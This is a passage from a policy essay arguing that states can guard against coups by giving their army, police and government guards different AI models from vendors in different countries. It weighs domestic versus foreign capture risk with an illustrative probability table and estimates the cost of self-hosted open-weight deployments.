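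Ethiopia is much poorer, and it imported all the armed drones it flew in the Tigray war in 2021. They came from Turkey, China and Iran, so no single foreign government could cut off all of them. This shows that a poor country can find suppliers in several countries, although these drones were not frontier AI systems. However, the air force operated all three types, so a disloyal air force commander could have controlled them all.

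### Who is harder to capture?

A local coup plotter can arrest a domestic vendor's managers or threaten their families. This is harder to do to a company in Paris or California. But a foreign government may support the coup or use its control of the technology to decide who wins.

France has both reversed a coup and carried one out in its former colonies. In February 1964, French paratroopers restored Gabon's president, Léon M'ba, within two days of his overthrow. In September 1979, French troops removed Jean-Bédel Bokassa, the ruler of the Central African Republic, and installed his predecessor. A government that controls the AI in another state's forces might have that kind of influence without sending troops.

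Suppose a plotter has a 20% chance of capturing any domestic vendor and a 5% chance of capturing any foreign one. Each foreign government also has a 5% chance of backing him and ordering all its vendors to help. The total risk for one foreign vendor is 1 − 0.95², or just under 10%, about half that of a domestic vendor. The risk of losing two vendors depends on where they are:

| Two vendors | Chance that the plotter controls both |
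|---|---|
| Both from the same foreign country | 5.2% |
| Both domestic | 4% |
| One domestic, one foreign | 2% |
| From two different foreign countries | 1% |

The percentages are invented and treat the remaining risks as independent. They show how two vendors from one foreign country can be worse than two domestic ones, even though each foreign vendor is safer on its own. The figure for two domestic vendors is too low when the plotter is the head of state, who can pressure both at once.

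### Does a small state need the best model?

A domestic balance only requires a state's forces to match one another. If the army and the police both use models a year behind the frontier, neither has an advantage. If the army then buys the leading model and the police keep the old one, the army's AI can handle tasks eight times as long, assuming that task length still doubles every four months. Upgrading only one force can therefore upset the balance more than leaving both with older models.

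This changes if a plotter gets a frontier model from abroad and uses it to break into the other forces' systems. A small state can reduce that danger by keeping weapons off the internet and limiting them to threshold tasks, where a better model adds little, but it still needs competent engineers. Ministère des Armées' *Defence AI* reports that drone software on the Ukrainian front lasts less than 12 weeks before the enemy identifies it and may exploit a flaw. It also quotes a French official praising Ukrainians who can build AI "in a garage" with very few resources. Together, these suggest that frequent updates matter more than a huge model.

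A state that must defend itself against a neighbour with frontier AI may need an American or Chinese vendor for its air defences or intelligence. It can still keep that vendor's systems out of the forces that guard the government.

### The cheapest workable arrangement

The cheapest arrangement is to give the army, the police and the government's guards different open-weight base models, with each force running its model on computers it controls. One force could use Mistral Large 4, which organisations can run on their own servers, according to Euronews' *Mistral publie son dernier modèle d'IA, donnant aux sociétés plus de contrôle* (2026). Another could use Z.ai's GLM-5.3, and the third Amazon's Ergo. The three developers are in different countries.

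The machines would be fairly cheap. If each of the three forces bought two servers, one as a spare, the six servers would cost $2.4 million, assuming $400,000 for a server with eight advanced chips. Fifteen engineers per force at $80,000 each would add $3.6 million a year. Excluding drones, buildings and electricity, the first year would cost about $6 million, less than 5% of South Korea's initial support for its five teams.

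No force should be stronger than the other two combined, especially near the capital. Each needs its own engineers and simple software to connect its model to its data, rather than a shared integrator. The forces should also test each other's systems and update their models at about the same time. Allies could share the cost of testing new models without agreeing on which one to use.

This would not stop a head of state whom all three forces obey. But if open-weight releases ended, it would hold up better than a defence against foreign armies, because the three forces' models would become outdated at about the same time. The balance between the forces would stay largely intact unless one of them found a better model elsewhere.
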